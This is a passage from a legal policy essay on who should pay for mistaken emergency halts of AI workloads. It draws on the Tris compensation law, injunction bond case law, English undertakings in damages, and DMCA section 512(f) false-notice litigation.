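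The courts gave the pajama makers little help. In June 1977 a federal judge in South Carolina declared the ban void because the commission had skipped the required notice and hearings. But shops were still returning pajamas, and the commission could still sue individual sellers. A group of makers then sued the government for about $30 million and lost in the D.C. Circuit in *Jayvee Brand, Inc. v. United States* (1983). The court held that an agency that uses the wrong procedure to make a policy decision is still exercising discretion, so it is immune from damages. The Supreme Court's later decision in *Berkovitz* gives claimants a better answer to that argument. But the D.C. Circuit also reasoned that private people cannot make regulations and so could never be liable for making one badly. An AI agency would probably make the same argument about a halt order.

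Congress passed a compensation bill in 1978, but on November 8 President Carter refused to sign it. His statement, printed in the Congressional Record (1978), called the bill an "unprecedented and unwise" use of taxpayers' money. He argued that both the fire standards and the ban had been justified. He warned that if the government paid this time, it might have to pay whenever new research showed that a product used to meet a safety standard was dangerous, and that it might also pay firms that had kept selling Tris after they should have known better.

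The bill's supporters thought the government had caused the problem by requiring flame resistance without checking what the chemicals would do to children. Accounts differed on whether it had forced anyone to use Tris. According to a budget office paper in the Ronald Reagan Presidential Library's *TRIS (Chemical Flame Retardant)*, the standards did not mention Tris and other flame-resistant materials were available. A trade association witness said companies preferred Tris for the feel and price of the fabric. The South Carolina judge found that Tris was the only available retardant that worked on polyester and similar fabrics. Both accounts could be true, because a company could avoid Tris by giving up those fabrics.

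In 1978, the Justice Department's witness wanted compensation to require proof of government wrongdoing. He said the closest precedent was *Mizokami v. United States*, in which the Court of Claims awarded spinach growers $301,974.33. He said that award was based on government negligence and that a procedural mistake would not be enough. By 1981 the department had softened its position, telling the budget office that it saw merit in compensating companies that had made a serious effort to comply and to sell a safe product.

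The same conflict could arise in AI. Suppose a regulator required companies to keep outside copies of their agents' records, then found that criminals were stealing the copies and ordered every such system to stop. The second order would be correct, so a fund for mistaken halts would pay nothing. The customers would still have a fair complaint, because they would have lost money by doing as they were told. To cover them, a legislature would need a separate rule for people who had relied on an earlier government requirement.

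President Reagan signed the compensation law, U.S. Congress' *Public Law 97-395* (1982), on December 30, 1982, more than five and a half years after the ban. It gave companies two years to sue in the Claims Court but did not itself award any money. The court had to consider, among other things, whether a company had acted in good faith, whether reasonable alternatives to Tris had existed and whether the company could feasibly have tested Tris itself. Anyone who had exported Tris goods made for the American market on or after June 14, 1978 could not claim.

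A maker could recover what unsold goods had cost to produce, minus their remaining value. If a pair of pajamas had cost $3 to make and was now worth 20 cents as rags, the claim was $2.80, plus any unreimbursed costs of returning and disposing of it. The law excluded lost profits, legal fees and interest. American consumer prices had risen by about 60% since the ban, so even a company paid its full claim would have recovered much less than its real loss.

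Before the law passed, the Congressional Budget Office estimated its cost at $56 million, and the clothing makers' association estimated it at $50.1 million. There is no known published total of the court's awards.

The long wait had also made the public less safe. In early 1981 companies were still storing 4.4 million Tris garments in the hope that Congress would pay for them. The safety commission found that some garments had gone back on sale and attributed this partly to uncertainty about who would bear the loss. Congress eventually required claimants to prove they had disposed of the goods lawfully, but it could have imposed that requirement in 1977 if a compensation law had already existed.

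### Relief after the event or a right in advance

| Route to payment | Time taken | Known amount | Main gaps |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cranberry payments | Promise within a year | $8 million to $8.5 million | Contaminated berries |
| EU vegetable relief | Less than seven months | €227 million | Vegetables outside the list |
| Frunet's lawsuit | More than five years after filing | A middle six-figure sum in euros | Most of the amount claimed |
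| Tris law | More than five years to get a right to sue | No known total | Lost profits, legal fees and interest |

An existing right to compensation does not always lead to faster payment. Frunet could sue as soon as its case was ready, but it had to prove the city was liable and then argue about how much it had lost. The EU could move quickly because it paid for produce that growers had withdrawn, without having to decide who was at fault. Congress took years over compensation for Tris largely because its members and two administrations disagreed about who was to blame.

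This is another reason for a fund to refund AI customers' computing fees immediately and settle their other losses later. Settling those losses would probably take about as long as any other commercial lawsuit.

Relief can cover more people than a standing right to compensation, because legislators can see who was hurt before they decide whom to include. The EU paid growers far from Hamburg whom nobody had accused, while American law gave tomato growers nothing after the mistaken warning of 2008. But someone has to list who qualifies, and those left out have little recourse. Software companies affected by a halt might be harder to list than vegetables, because an official could easily forget those that rent computers through a reseller rather than directly.

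**Political influence** is the best reason to prefer a standing right. In a July 1981 letter in the Reagan library's Tris files, Representative Carroll Campbell of South Carolina, a textile state, complained to the White House budget director about the decision to oppose compensation. He wrote that the industry could line up half of each house of Congress on trade matters, and that any move that looked hostile to textiles could endanger the president's economic plan. His Senate ally, Strom Thurmond, chaired the committee that handled the bill.

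According to a White House memo the following March, officials in several agencies disliked the bill in private, but in public "everyone is hoping that someone else will bite the bullet." At the time, the bill was stuck in a House subcommittee, and White House staff expected it to move once the chairman left to become a judge. This history suggests that a less organized industry would have had a harder time getting the money, though the pajama makers may still have deserved it.

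The cranberry growers also had influential supporters. During the scare, Richard Nixon and John F. Kennedy, who would soon run against each other for president, both publicly consumed cranberries in Wisconsin. The government promised its payments within the next year, though there is no proof that the coming election was the reason.

After a mistaken halt, a developer as large as Anthropic could hire lobbyists and keep the story in the news. The X-ray company could do neither, and legislators would soon lose interest in its lost weekend. If the law already gave customers a right to compensation, the company would have the same claim as a large developer. Lobbyists would still try to shape the statute, but they would have to do so before anyone knew which companies an agency would stop.

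Waiting to decide on compensation lets a government see the size of the bill before it agrees to pay and exclude people who behaved badly, as Congress did with the Tris exporters. Promising unlimited compensation in advance could be very expensive if one order stopped a model that thousands of businesses used. A legislature could therefore cap the fund's total payments for any one halt and decide afterward about losses above the cap. Companies would then be compensated routinely for small mistakes and would need political support only after the largest ones.

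## Court experience with security bonds

The cranberry growers and pajama makers had to wait for politicians to find money for them. With a security bond, a person who wants a court to stop someone must guarantee payment before any loss occurs. American courts have worked with these bonds for well over a century. Their decisions suggest that a restrained party with a good claim can usually collect something, though it may recover far less than it lost.

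### From the application to the payout

If a statute had let the security firm in the Friday-night example go to a federal court instead of phoning an agency, the firm would have asked for a temporary restraining order, which bars someone from an action until the court can hold a hearing. The order lasts up to 14 days unless the court extends it, and in a true emergency a judge can issue it without hearing from the other side, according to Florida Justice's *FRCP 65 Injunctions*. After a hearing, the judge can replace it with a preliminary injunction, which usually lasts until the end of the case.

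Rule 65(c) requires security for either order, in an amount the judge sets. Applicants rarely deposit cash with the court. As Crouch (2026) explains in *The Risk of a Preliminary Answer*, they buy a bond from a surety, typically a large insurer, which promises to pay the restrained party up to a stated sum. The surety charges a small percentage of that sum each year and often wants collateral for a large bond. If the surety has to pay, it recovers the money from the applicant, so it bears the loss only if the applicant can't repay it.

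The restrained party can claim against the bond if the order later proves wrongful. Judge Lynch (2007), in *Global NAPs, Inc. v. Verizon New England, Inc.*, held that an order is wrongful if the party had a right all along to do what it forbade, even if the judge who issued it made no mistake on the evidence available at the time. Federal courts therefore judge the order in hindsight, as German courts do when they compensate people who only appeared dangerous.

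An applicant can't avoid liability on its security by dropping its case. In *Windstream*, the applicant, D.I.D., withdrew its suit after the court dissolved the restraining order against Windstream, and Windstream still pursued the security. The Second Circuit measured Windstream's loss by the market value of the services the order required it to supply.

A compute statute should make compensation depend on whether the danger existed, rather than copy the "right all along" test. Under that test, if the statute let a court stop any workload that reasonably appeared dangerous, the X-ray company arguably had no right to keep running on Friday night, even though its agent was harmless.

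A restrained party that has shown the order was wrongful can claim on the bond by filing a motion in the same case. It must prove that the order caused its loss, but it need not prove the exact amount.

None of this helps if the applicant is a federal agency, because the *Federal Rules of Civil Procedure* exempt it from giving security. And if the agency could issue its own halt order, it would not need a court's permission, so Rule 65(c) would not apply.

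### How InterDigital collected half a million dollars

InterDigital, a wireless technology company, filed a complaint with the US International Trade Commission accusing Nokia of infringing its patents. Nokia argued that a 1999 agreement required the companies to arbitrate the dispute. In March 2008 a federal court in New York agreed and ordered InterDigital to arbitrate and to pause its commission case against Nokia. The court required Nokia to post a $500,000 bond.

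The injunction lasted about four months. In July 2008 the Second Circuit threw it out because Nokia had given up its right to arbitrate by repeatedly going to court over the same questions. InterDigital asked to collect on the bond in April 2009. Most of its loss was lawyers' fees, and in a one-paragraph order in March 2010 the trial judge refused to award any of them.

In *Nokia Corporation v. InterDigital, Inc.*, Judge Parker (2011) sent the case back to the lower court. In the United States each side normally pays its own lawyers, so a company cannot use the bond to recover what it spent fighting the injunction. But InterDigital had also paid lawyers to do what the injunction required, and the bond could cover that. Parker also held that courts should presume in favor of payment, so once InterDigital proved that the injunction had caused a loss, Nokia would have to give a good reason for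 withholding the money.

On the second attempt, Batts (2011), in *Nokia Corp. v. InterDigital, Inc*, allowed $6,437 for the motion to pause the commission's case and $574,542 for the arbitration, a total of $580,979. InterDigital received the full $500,000 bond, or 86% of its proven loss. The judge did not consider its claim for the cost of running two separate cases at the commission because the bond was already used up. The Second Circuit upheld the award at the end of April 2012, according to Bishop's *2nd Circ. Backs Fee Order Against Nokia In Wireless IP Fight* (2012).

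InterDigital therefore recovered most of its proven loss, but the dispute continued for almost four years after the injunction ended, and a small company might not survive that long.

Verizon collected much faster in *Global NAPs*. It wanted to cut off another telephone company, Global NAPs, over unpaid charges. Global NAPs won injunctions that kept its service on while it argued that it owed nothing, and it put up $16 million as security. The court lifted the second injunction on April 18, 2006, after Global NAPs lost. Verizon asked for the money that day and had it by May 17. Verizon held the money during the appeal, which took another year.

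The main difference was the type of loss. Verizon charged by the minute and could calculate what it was owed from its own records. A suspended AI customer could prove its wasted computing fees in much the same way, but a claim for a lost hospital contract would probably take longer to resolve. In *Global NAPs*, the customer had to post the security, so if the X-ray company sued its compute provider to get its machines turned back on, it might have to post a bond too.

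### The bond as a ceiling

In a footnote to *W.R. Grace & Co. v. Local Union 759* (1983), the Supreme Court wrote that a party harmed by a mistaken injunction has no claim for damages without a bond. Crouch points out that the bond therefore creates the claim as well as securing it. Without a bond, a party can still sue for malicious prosecution, but that does not help someone harmed by an honest mistake.

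The restrained party can normally recover no more than the amount of the bond. Judge Posner (1983) applied this rule in *Coyne-Delany Co., Inc. v. Capital Development Board*, a dispute over prison toilets. Coyne-Delany's flush valves had malfunctioned, so the state of Illinois specified a competitor's valves for the next phase. Coyne-Delany sued and got a restraining order the day before the state was to open bids. The state asked for a $50,000 bond, but the judge who issued the restraining order set it at $5,000 because he expected the order to last only a week. A second judge then issued an injunction and refused to raise the bond, and the project stayed on hold for more than nine months.

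Meanwhile, the lowest bid rose from $214,000 to $270,000, and the state claimed the $56,000 difference. Inflation of 14% explained some of the increase, but the remaining $26,000 or so was still five times the bond. Posner held that the state could recover no more than $5,000, because Coyne-Delany had sued in good faith. He reasoned that applicants need to know the most they could lose, so that they can drop the case if the bond is too high. That is fair to applicants, but the other side can lose most of its claim if a judge underestimates how long an order will last. A bond for a compute halt should therefore cover a fixed number of days and be recalculated if the halt continues.

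Judge Easterbrook (2000), in *Mead Johnson & Company v. Abbott Laboratories*, advised trial judges to err on the high side when setting bonds. Mead Johnson had obtained an injunction that stopped its competitor Abbott from labeling infant formula "1st Choice of Doctors." Abbott asked for a $50 million bond, but the trial judge set it at $1 million, based on the cost of printing new labels and promotional material. Abbott estimated its direct costs at $5.8 million, and Mead Johnson conceded that each percentage point of lost market share would cost Abbott about $10 million. The appeals court reversed the injunction, but Abbott had to absorb any loss above $1 million.

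Easterbrook reasoned that setting a bond too high does little harm, because the restrained party must still prove its loss and a solvent company pays only a small fee for the guarantee. His argument is convincing for a company as large as Mead Johnson. But at a fee of 1% a year, a $50 million bond would cost $500,000 annually, which could be too much for a small security firm.

In *Nintendo v. Lewis Galoob Toys* (1994), another appeals court approved paying an entire $15 million bond to the company that sold the Game Genie, a device that let players alter Nintendo's games.

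| Restrained party | Bond | Loss | Payment |
|---|---|---|---|
| State of Illinois | $5,000 | $56,000 claimed | No more than $5,000 |
| InterDigital | $500,000 | $580,979 proved | $500,000 |
| Verizon | $16 million | Over $17 million by the court's estimate | $16 million |
| Abbott | $1 million | $5.8 million in estimated direct costs, plus lost sales | No more than $1 million |
| Galoob | $15 million | At least $15 million | $15 million |

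These cases probably make bonds look less adequate than they are. A company whose loss is well below the bond has less reason to keep litigating, so its case is less likely to reach an appeals court. There is no known national count of bonds, waivers or payouts to check this against. Bond amounts vary widely, and the largest tend to come from drug patent cases. When Apotex began selling a generic version of the blood thinner Plavix in 2006, it asked for a $4 billion bond and the court set $400 million, according to Crouch. In another patent dispute, the District of Delaware required $26 million from the drug company Galderma.

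### When judges waive the bond or refuse to pay

Most federal appeals courts now presume that a wrongfully restrained party should be paid from the bond. Judge Posner held that the applicant's good faith alone does not justify refusing payment, because the payment is compensation, not punishment. An unreasonable claim by the restrained party, or its failure to limit its loss, can justify refusal. Posner also let the trial judge consider that the applicant, Coyne-Delany, had relied on a state court decision that a higher court later reversed.

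A minority view leaves payment to the trial judge's discretion. The Fifth Circuit took this view in *H & R Block v. McCaslin* (1976), though Parker noted that a later decision from that court points the other way. The presumption would suit compute halts better, because a customer deciding whether to pay for an emergency replacement needs some idea of whether it will get the money back.

Judges can also waive the bond at the start, which under *W.R. Grace* leaves the restrained party with no claim. Appeals courts disagree about when judges may do this. In *Otsuka America Pharmaceutical, Inc. v. Hetero Labs Limited* (2026), the Federal Circuit applied one of the strictest approaches. A trial judge had stopped Hetero from selling a generic drug and required no bond from Otsuka, calling Hetero's possible losses speculative and worrying that a bond of several million dollars would discourage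 people from going to court. The Federal Circuit upheld the injunction but sent the bond question back, because courts in the trial judge's region do not waive bonds for orders that stop a business from making money. Most suspensions of rented AI workloads would also stop a business from making money.

Courts are more lenient with applicants who have little money and are not suing for profit. In *Wisconsin Heritages, Inc. v. Harris* (Environmental Law Reporter, 1980), a judge declined to require a bond from a nonprofit trying to save a historic mansion from demolition. Other nonprofits have had to post modest sums, such as the $10,000 an environmental group deposited to get an injunction in *Habitat Education Center v. United States Forest Service*. The group would have lost only the temporary use of the money if it had won, but it risked losing all of it after a court vacated the injunction.

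### Claims that go beyond the bond

Two American statutes give people more protection when a court orders officials to seize property without warning. The Lanham Act allows such seizures of counterfeit goods, and the Defend Trade Secrets Act of 2016 allows them, in extraordinary circumstances, to stop someone from spreading stolen trade secrets. Both require the applicant to post security but also let the victim of a wrongful seizure sue the applicant. The victim can recover compensation for lost profits and damage to its reputation, usually its lawyers' fees, and punitive damages if the applicant acted in bad faith.

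An honest applicant can also be liable. In *Waco International v. KHK Scaffolding* (2002), the Fifth Circuit explained that seizing goods as counterfeit can be wrongful if most of them were legitimate, even if the applicant acted in good faith. Under a similar rule, the security firm would have to compensate the X-ray company for an honest mistake, and the bond might not limit what the firm owed. Many firms would probably stop asking for halts because of this risk.

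The trade secrets law is the closer model for shared computers. If marshals seize a server because one customer has put stolen designs on it, and thirty other companies keep files there, those companies can claim against the applicant. Under the act, the security does not limit what third parties can recover. The law also covers "excessive" seizures, so the thirty companies might have a claim even if the accusation against the first customer was true. A compute statute could likewise cover "excessive" halts, such as one that stopped a whole data center because of one dangerous agent.

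Judges must also write these seizure orders to interrupt third parties' business as little as possible, and must hold a hearing within seven days. But courts have granted few of these orders, and no known decision has tested the third-party provision on a large scale.

### Promises instead of bonds in England and the EU

English courts usually ask for a promise instead of a bond. A private applicant for an injunction gives an "undertaking in damages," agreeing to pay for the loss if the court later decides the injunction should not have been granted. The promise normally has no cap, and the court can demand a deposit or guarantee if it doubts the applicant could pay. An uncapped promise avoids the Illinois problem, in which one early guess fixed the most that anyone could recover, but it exposes honest applicants to more risk.

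English judges have granted injunctions to applicants too poor to cover the losses an injunction might cause. In *Allen v Jambo Holdings* (1980), a widow asked the court to keep an airplane in England after its propeller had killed her husband. She was on legal aid, so her promise to compensate the airplane's owners if the injunction proved unjustified was worth little, but the Court of Appeal kept the injunction in place.

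Public bodies generally do not have to give the promise when they are enforcing the law. In the leading case, *Hoffmann-La Roche v Secretary of State for Trade and Industry* (1974), the government wanted to enforce an order cutting the prices of the tranquilizers Librium and Valium. The company argued that the order was invalid and that the government should cover its losses if a court agreed. The House of Lords sided with the government.

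In *Financial Services Authority v Sinaloa Gold plc* (2013), the UK Supreme Court extended this reasoning to the losses of third parties. The Financial Services Authority (FSA), then Britain's financial regulator, suspected two companies of promoting shares illegally and obtained a court order freezing their assets without telling them beforehand. Barclays, a bank affected by the order but not accused of wrongdoing, wanted the FSA to promise to cover any losses the order caused third parties. The court refused to require this because a public authority needs to give such a promise only if particular circumstances justify it, as White & Case explained in *FSA not required to compensate banks for damages caused by wrongly granted injunctions* (2013).

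Lord Mance worried that a regulator would be most hesitant to give the promise at the start, before the court had heard the other side. He also said that a blanket promise would give third parties no reason to raise their real concerns, according to the Solicitors Journal's *FSA did not need to cover third party losses from freezing injunction*. The second argument applies better to a bank than to the X-ray company. A bank receives the freezing order and can ask for protection, but a customer may learn of a halt only when its machines stop, after much of the loss has happened.

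European Union law gives countries more choice. Under a 2004 directive on enforcing intellectual property rights, courts must be able to order "appropriate compensation" when an injunction lapses or turns out to have protected an invalid right. In *Bayer v Richter* (2019), two companies had sold generic contraceptives before anyone had ruled on Bayer's patent, which later proved invalid. Hungarian law could deny them compensation because they had failed to avoid their own losses. The EU's Court of Justice accepted this, provided that the national court considered all the circumstances, including whether Bayer had abused the procedure.

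In *Mylan v Gilead* (2024), the same court accepted Finland's stricter rule, under which the applicant must pay compensation even if it did nothing wrong. Judges must still be able to adjust the award to the circumstances, for example if the restrained company contributed to its own loss. The X-ray company would receive compensation for the Friday-night mistake under the Finnish rule, but it might get nothing under the Hungarian one if a judge thought it should have warned its provider about the backups.

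### Bonds in suits against the government

The exemption for federal agencies covers only injunctions the government requests, so the government can demand a bond when someone else asks a court to restrain it. The White House's March 2025 memorandum, *Ensuring the Enforcement of Federal Rule of Civil Procedure 65(c)*, tells agencies to do so whenever they can show that an injunction would cost them money, unless extraordinary circumstances justify an exception. Agencies must ask for security equal to the government's potential costs and argue that a plaintiff who does not comply should lose the injunction. The White House's *Fact Sheet* (2025) presented the policy as a way to make people who seek injunctions cover the losses from wrongly issued ones.

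The memorandum binds only agencies, so judges still decide what bond amount is proper. In several later suits against the administration, judges set nominal bonds or required none. No count of those decisions is known.

One of the token bonds was set in Anthropic's case against the government. In early 2026 the Defense Department labeled the company a supply-chain risk after it refused to let the military use its models for mass surveillance of Americans or for fully autonomous weapons. President Trump also told every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's products. A federal judge in California found that these measures were probably illegal retaliation and blocked them with a preliminary injunction. The government asked for a bond, arguing that the injunction might force it to spend money on technology it did not want. The judge answered that the injunction did not require the government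 to buy anything and set the bond at $100.

The $100 bond in Anthropic's case is a reassuring precedent for a customer who sues to lift a halt order. If judges accepted an agency's full estimate of what a dangerous AI system might cost it, the X-ray company could never afford the bond. But Anthropic's case was easier than most. An injunction that turned a suspect agent back on could expose the government to real costs, so a judge might require a larger bond.

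The Anthropic case also shows a possible drawback of compensation. To get a preliminary injunction, a company usually has to show harm that money cannot repair later. Anthropic's finance chief projected that the company would lose between hundreds of millions and several billion dollars in revenue in 2026. Lost revenue often doesn't count as irreparable harm, but here it probably did, partly because the government did not dispute that Anthropic could never recover the money from the government. If a new statute promised compensation for mistaken halts, an agency could argue that suspended customers no longer needed an urgent injunction. The drafters could prevent this by stating that a right to compensation is not a reason to continue a halt.

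### Fitting a bond to a compute halt

Courts have trouble estimating the loss a restraint will cause, even when they have time. The judge in *Mead Johnson* held a three-day hearing and still set a bond that covered only a small part of the likely loss. A tribunal dealing with a suspected runaway AI system might have only an hour, and it might not yet know who the customer is.

A formula would at least give the tribunal a starting point. Suppose the X-ray company rents 50 machines at $4 an hour each, so a 60-hour halt wastes $12,000 of computing. The statute could set the first bond at ten times the fees for the expected length of the halt, or $120,000, and let the tribunal change it after hearing from the customer. If the company then lost a hospital contract and proved a total loss of $300,000, the original bond would cover 40%. The multiple of ten is arbitrary, and the bond would be too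 small for a customer whose computing is cheap but whose service is valuable. But the provider could supply the figures for the formula within minutes.

The requester could also **post the security after the halt**, perhaps within three days. This would avoid delaying an urgent request, but by Monday the security firm would know that it had been wrong and would have good reason not to post anything.

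Existing cases offer limited help on whether a bond can cover losses from before it was given or increased. In *Mead Johnson & Co. v. Abbott Labs* (2000), Abbott asked for a larger bond after winning its appeal. The Seventh Circuit refused because an applicant must be able to see how much it could owe and decide not to take the injunction. An increase made while an injunction is still in force can help the restrained party, but it may cover only later losses. In *Meyers v. Block* (1887), however, the Supreme Court read one bond as covering losses from both before and after it was given. A bond can therefore cover losses from the start of a restraint if its terms allow it.

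A statute could make this explicit by holding requesters liable, up to the amount set by the formula, from the moment they ask for a halt. The bond would then guarantee a debt that already existed. Firms that expect to make regular requests would do better to buy a standing bond in advance, much as American importers use a single bond to cover a year of shipments. A security firm could then ask for a halt at midnight without first finding a surety.

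**Many customers may share one bond.** Rule 65(c) protects a "party" that a court has wrongfully restrained. If the order is addressed to the data center's owner, the X-ray company probably isn't a party and might get nothing. A compute statute would have to name suspended customers as beneficiaries, and even then the bond might not cover their losses. If a halt cost 200 customers $5 million in total, a $1 million bond would pay each customer 20% of its losses.

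The provider knows how many customers use the machines, so the statute could require it to report the number promptly and let the tribunal increase the bond accordingly. The prospect of a larger bond would also give the requester a reason to ask for a narrower halt. Unlimited liability to third parties, as in the trade secrets law, would compensate customers more fully, but few sureties would guarantee an unlimited sum and few requesters could pay it. A public fund could cover losses above the bond instead.

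Some people with accurate warnings can't afford a bond, such as a graduate student who is the first to notice that an AI agent is copying itself to other computers. A waiver would let the student's request go ahead, but the customer would bear the loss if the student was wrong. It would be better for the fund to cover that loss when the requester cannot pay. Requesters who turn out to be right should also get their costs back. The Federal Circuit noted in *Otsuka* that local rules in Delaware already let a party recover reasonable bond premiums as court costs.

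Wealthy requesters might not need a bond. An Idaho law on bad-faith patent claims allows a court to waive its bond if the patent owner shows it has enough assets to cover the likely costs, according to JD Supra's *Latest Federal Court Cases*. A company as large as Amazon could make a similar showing once a year. The waiver should remove only the guarantee and leave the requester liable, because under *W.R. Grace* a customer without a bond would otherwise have no claim.

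The same distinction helps with **exempt agencies**. Customers need a law that makes the federal government liable, but they do not need it to buy a guarantee, because it is unlikely to go bankrupt. Congress could keep the exemption in Rule 65(c) and have a public fund pay for mistaken halts that an agency orders or requests. If Congress thought that too expensive, it could start with the costs of complying. In *Sinaloa Gold*, the FSA was willing to pay third parties these costs but not their other losses. A fund limited in this way would pay for the weekend's work by the data center's engineers, but not for the X-ray company's lost contract.

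The statute would also have to decide who is responsible when a private warning leads to a government order, as it did on Friday night. Making the security firm post a bond whenever it phoned an agency would treat an ordinary tip like a lawsuit. The agency can check a tip and decide not to act on it, so the fund should pay if the agency acts on one by mistake. Only private parties who ask a tribunal, or the provider directly, to stop someone else's computing would then have to post a bond.

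## Court cases and notice counts on knowingly false notices

A security bond can make a requester pay for an honest mistake, but section 512(f) of the US copyright statute makes senders pay only for notices they knew were false. Users have been suing under that section for more than twenty years. Few have won against a sender who fought the case, mostly because they could not prove what the sender knew.

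### From takedown notice to restoration

A copyright owner starts the process by sending the host a signed notice, which must identify the copyrighted work and the material to remove, give contact details, and include a statement of good-faith belief that the use is unauthorized. The owner doesn't have to attach evidence or go to court. After the host removes the material, the user can send a counter-notice, swearing under penalty of perjury to a good-faith belief that the removal was a mistake. The host forwards the counter-notice to the owner and restores the material ten to fourteen business days later, unless the owner sues first.

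Under this process, if the X-ray company's machines stopped on Friday night and it sent a counter-notice on Monday, the machines could stay off for at least seventeen days. The company might not get them back even then. Goldman (2026) points out in *Does 512(f) Apply Differently to Counternotices Compared to Takedown Notices?* that the law doesn't require a host to honor a counter-notice. A host that refuses loses only its protection against the user's claims, and its contract with the user may rule out those claims anyway.

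Congress knew that the process favored the sender. The Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital rights group, quotes a 1998 Senate report in which the committee said it was "acutely concerned" with protecting users from unjustified removals (EFF, 2020). Section 512(f) was one of the measures meant to address that concern.

### What a user must prove besides knowledge

Section 512(f) covers only false statements about infringement. In a 2025 case between competitors, a court ruled that it does not cover a false claim to own the copyright, according to *Copyright Takedown Notices May Be Affecting Your Washing Machine Options* (Goldman, 2025). Someone who makes that claim may have committed perjury, but Goldman says no one has ever been prosecuted for it. An AI statute with the same gap would excuse someone who described a customer's network traffic accurately while posing as the customer's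 own head of security. An AI statute should cover false statements about who the sender is and how they know what they report, as well as about the danger itself.

The statement must also be material, meaning that it affected what the provider did. If the security firm reported copying to twelve servers when it knew there were eleven, the provider would have acted the same way. But if the firm left out that the servers belonged to a backup company, the provider might have waited if it had known. A statute should therefore cover facts that the sender knew and concealed.

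**Reliance** means that the provider removed the material because of the false statement. In *Amaretto v. Ozimals*, a dispute between sellers of virtual animals, the notice never led to a takedown, so there was no claim under section 512(f). A compute customer would have the same problem if it paid lawyers over the weekend to prevent a halt, or if its provider had already decided to suspend it because the provider's own software raised an alarm.

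The reliance requirement fits the Friday-night halt badly, because the firm told an agency and the data center relied on the agency's order. Someone who lied to the agency could argue that the data center never relied on the lie. The drafters would have to cover false statements that reach a provider through an official.

Loss is easier to establish. *Copyright Battles Over City Council Videos* (Goldman, 2025) describes a case in which a court accepted that a jury could consider the costs of setting up a new website, hiring a consultant to prepare counter-notices and paying lawyers. A user with no financial loss can still seek nominal damages, a token sum that recognizes the wrong.

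The damages include legal fees for getting the material back, but it is less clear whether they also include fees for the lawsuit over the false notice. The federal appeals court for the western states left that question open in its best-known decision on section 512(f).

Section 512(f) can also displace other legal claims that users might bring. In September 2026 an Oregon court let an artist pursue a claim over notices that had led to the suspension of online stores on Etsy and Shopify, but it dismissed a related claim for interference with business because federal law had displaced it. Earlier that month a Texas court held that section 512(f) provides only damages, so a judge can't use it to stop further false notices. An AI statute should preserve existing claims such as defamation, because otherwise it could leave some customers worse off.

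### How "knowingly" came to exclude carelessness

The first important ruling favored users. In 2003 someone leaked an archive of emails in which employees of Diebold, a maker of electronic voting machines, admitted to faults in the machines. Two Swarthmore College students posted the archive, and the news site IndyMedia linked to it, according to the Internet Law Treatise's *Online Policy Group v. Diebold, Inc*. Diebold sent copyright notices to the companies that provided the students and IndyMedia with hosting or internet access.

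In September 2004, a judge in the Northern District of California found Diebold liable for at least some of these claims in *Online Policy Group v. Diebold, Incorporated* (2004). He held that no reasonable copyright owner could have thought that copyright protected the emails about technical problems from this kind of use. He defined "knowingly" broadly, to include a sender who "should have known if it acted with reasonable care or diligence" that the statement was false, as quoted by Stanford CIS (2004).

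A higher court undermined that definition about two months later. Michael Rossi ran a website that invited visitors to "download full length movies online now." The Motion Picture Association of America (MPAA) told his internet provider that he was infringing its members' copyrights. The site apparently had no movies to download, but nobody at the MPAA had tried clicking the links, which would have revealed this.

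Rossi's site was offline for somewhere between one second and 72 hours, and he said he couldn't measure what he had lost. He sued under Hawaii law on claims including defamation and interference with his business, and lost. The Ninth Circuit's *Rossi v. Motion Picture Association of America* (2004) held that the association needed only an honest belief, and that section 512(f) does not punish an unknowing mistake even if the sender "acted unreasonably in making the mistake." The association also had a good reason for its mistake, since Rossi admitted that his own customers often believed the movies were on his site.

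The same court returned to the question in the "dancing baby" case. In February 2007 Stephanie Lenz posted a 29-second video of her children dancing in the kitchen to a Prince song. An assistant at Universal, which managed Prince's copyrights, put it on a list of more than 200 videos for YouTube to remove. He had checked whether a Prince song was the focus of each video, but his instructions did not mention fair use, the rule that allows some copying without permission. Lenz's first counter-notice lacked the required wording about perjury. YouTube restored the video in mid-July, about six weeks after telling her it had been removed.

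The Ninth Circuit's *Lenz v. Universal Music* (2015) required copyright owners to consider fair use before sending a takedown notice. Universal had declared a good-faith belief that the law did not permit the video, and that declaration could be a knowing falsehood if Universal had never considered fair use. The judges left it to a jury to decide whether a review by Universal's assistant was enough. But they added that a court could not overrule a sender's honest belief that a use was not fair use, even if the court would have reached the opposite conclusion.

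The court also allowed claims based on willful blindness. The user must show that the sender thought it highly probable that the notice was wrong and deliberately avoided finding out. Lenz had no evidence of this. The Supreme Court declined to hear the case in 2017, after the Department of Justice advised against taking it, and the parties settled in 2018 without a trial.

Channel 781, a group of volunteer journalists in Waltham, Massachusetts, tested the standard again. The group posted excerpts from a local TV station's recordings of city meetings. In September 2023 the station asked YouTube to remove fifteen videos, and YouTube also disabled the group's account, days before a local election. The station employee who chose the videos had read an email and watched a YouTube video about fair use. He decided that clips with commentary might be fair use but unedited clips were not.

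In August 2026 a federal judge ruled for the station. According to EFF, which represented the journalists, the judge acknowledged that the employee's analysis "may have been deficient" but held that the law didn't require the analysis to be reasonable. The journalists also argued that the station wanted to silence criticism of local officials. The judge found this irrelevant because the employee had sincerely considered fair use. EFF plans to appeal.

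In *A 512(f) Case Survived a Motion to Dismiss. Guess What Happened Next*, Goldman regards the ruling as typical. He had predicted years earlier that senders would escape liability by testifying that they had thought about fair use and decided it didn't apply. An earlier California decision, *Moonbug v. Babybus*, did treat carelessness as enough for liability, but the Massachusetts judge declined to follow it.

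Under the prevailing rule, an analyst who had watched one short video about rogue AI could mistake backups for an escape attempt, report them and owe nothing. The rule protects sincere amateurs, but a sender who learns more before reporting takes on more legal risk.

### What successful claimants received

Diebold agreed to pay $125,000 in damages and fees, according to EFF's *False Accusation of Infringement Results in Hefty Payment of Legal Fees, Damages*. It settled before *Rossi*, when the judge's "should have known" test still applied, and it also wanted to end an embarrassing story about its voting machines. The sum is therefore a poor guide to what a claimant could expect today.

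The best-documented award came in *Automattic v. Steiner*. Oliver Hotham, a student journalist, had published quotations from a press statement that a group called Straight Pride UK had sent him. According to the law firm Finnegan, the group then demanded that his blog's host, Automattic, remove the quotations as a breach of copyright. Automattic and Hotham sued together. The court awarded them $25,084, made up of $22,264 for legal fees, $960 for Hotham's lost time and $1,860 for the lost time of Automattic's staff.

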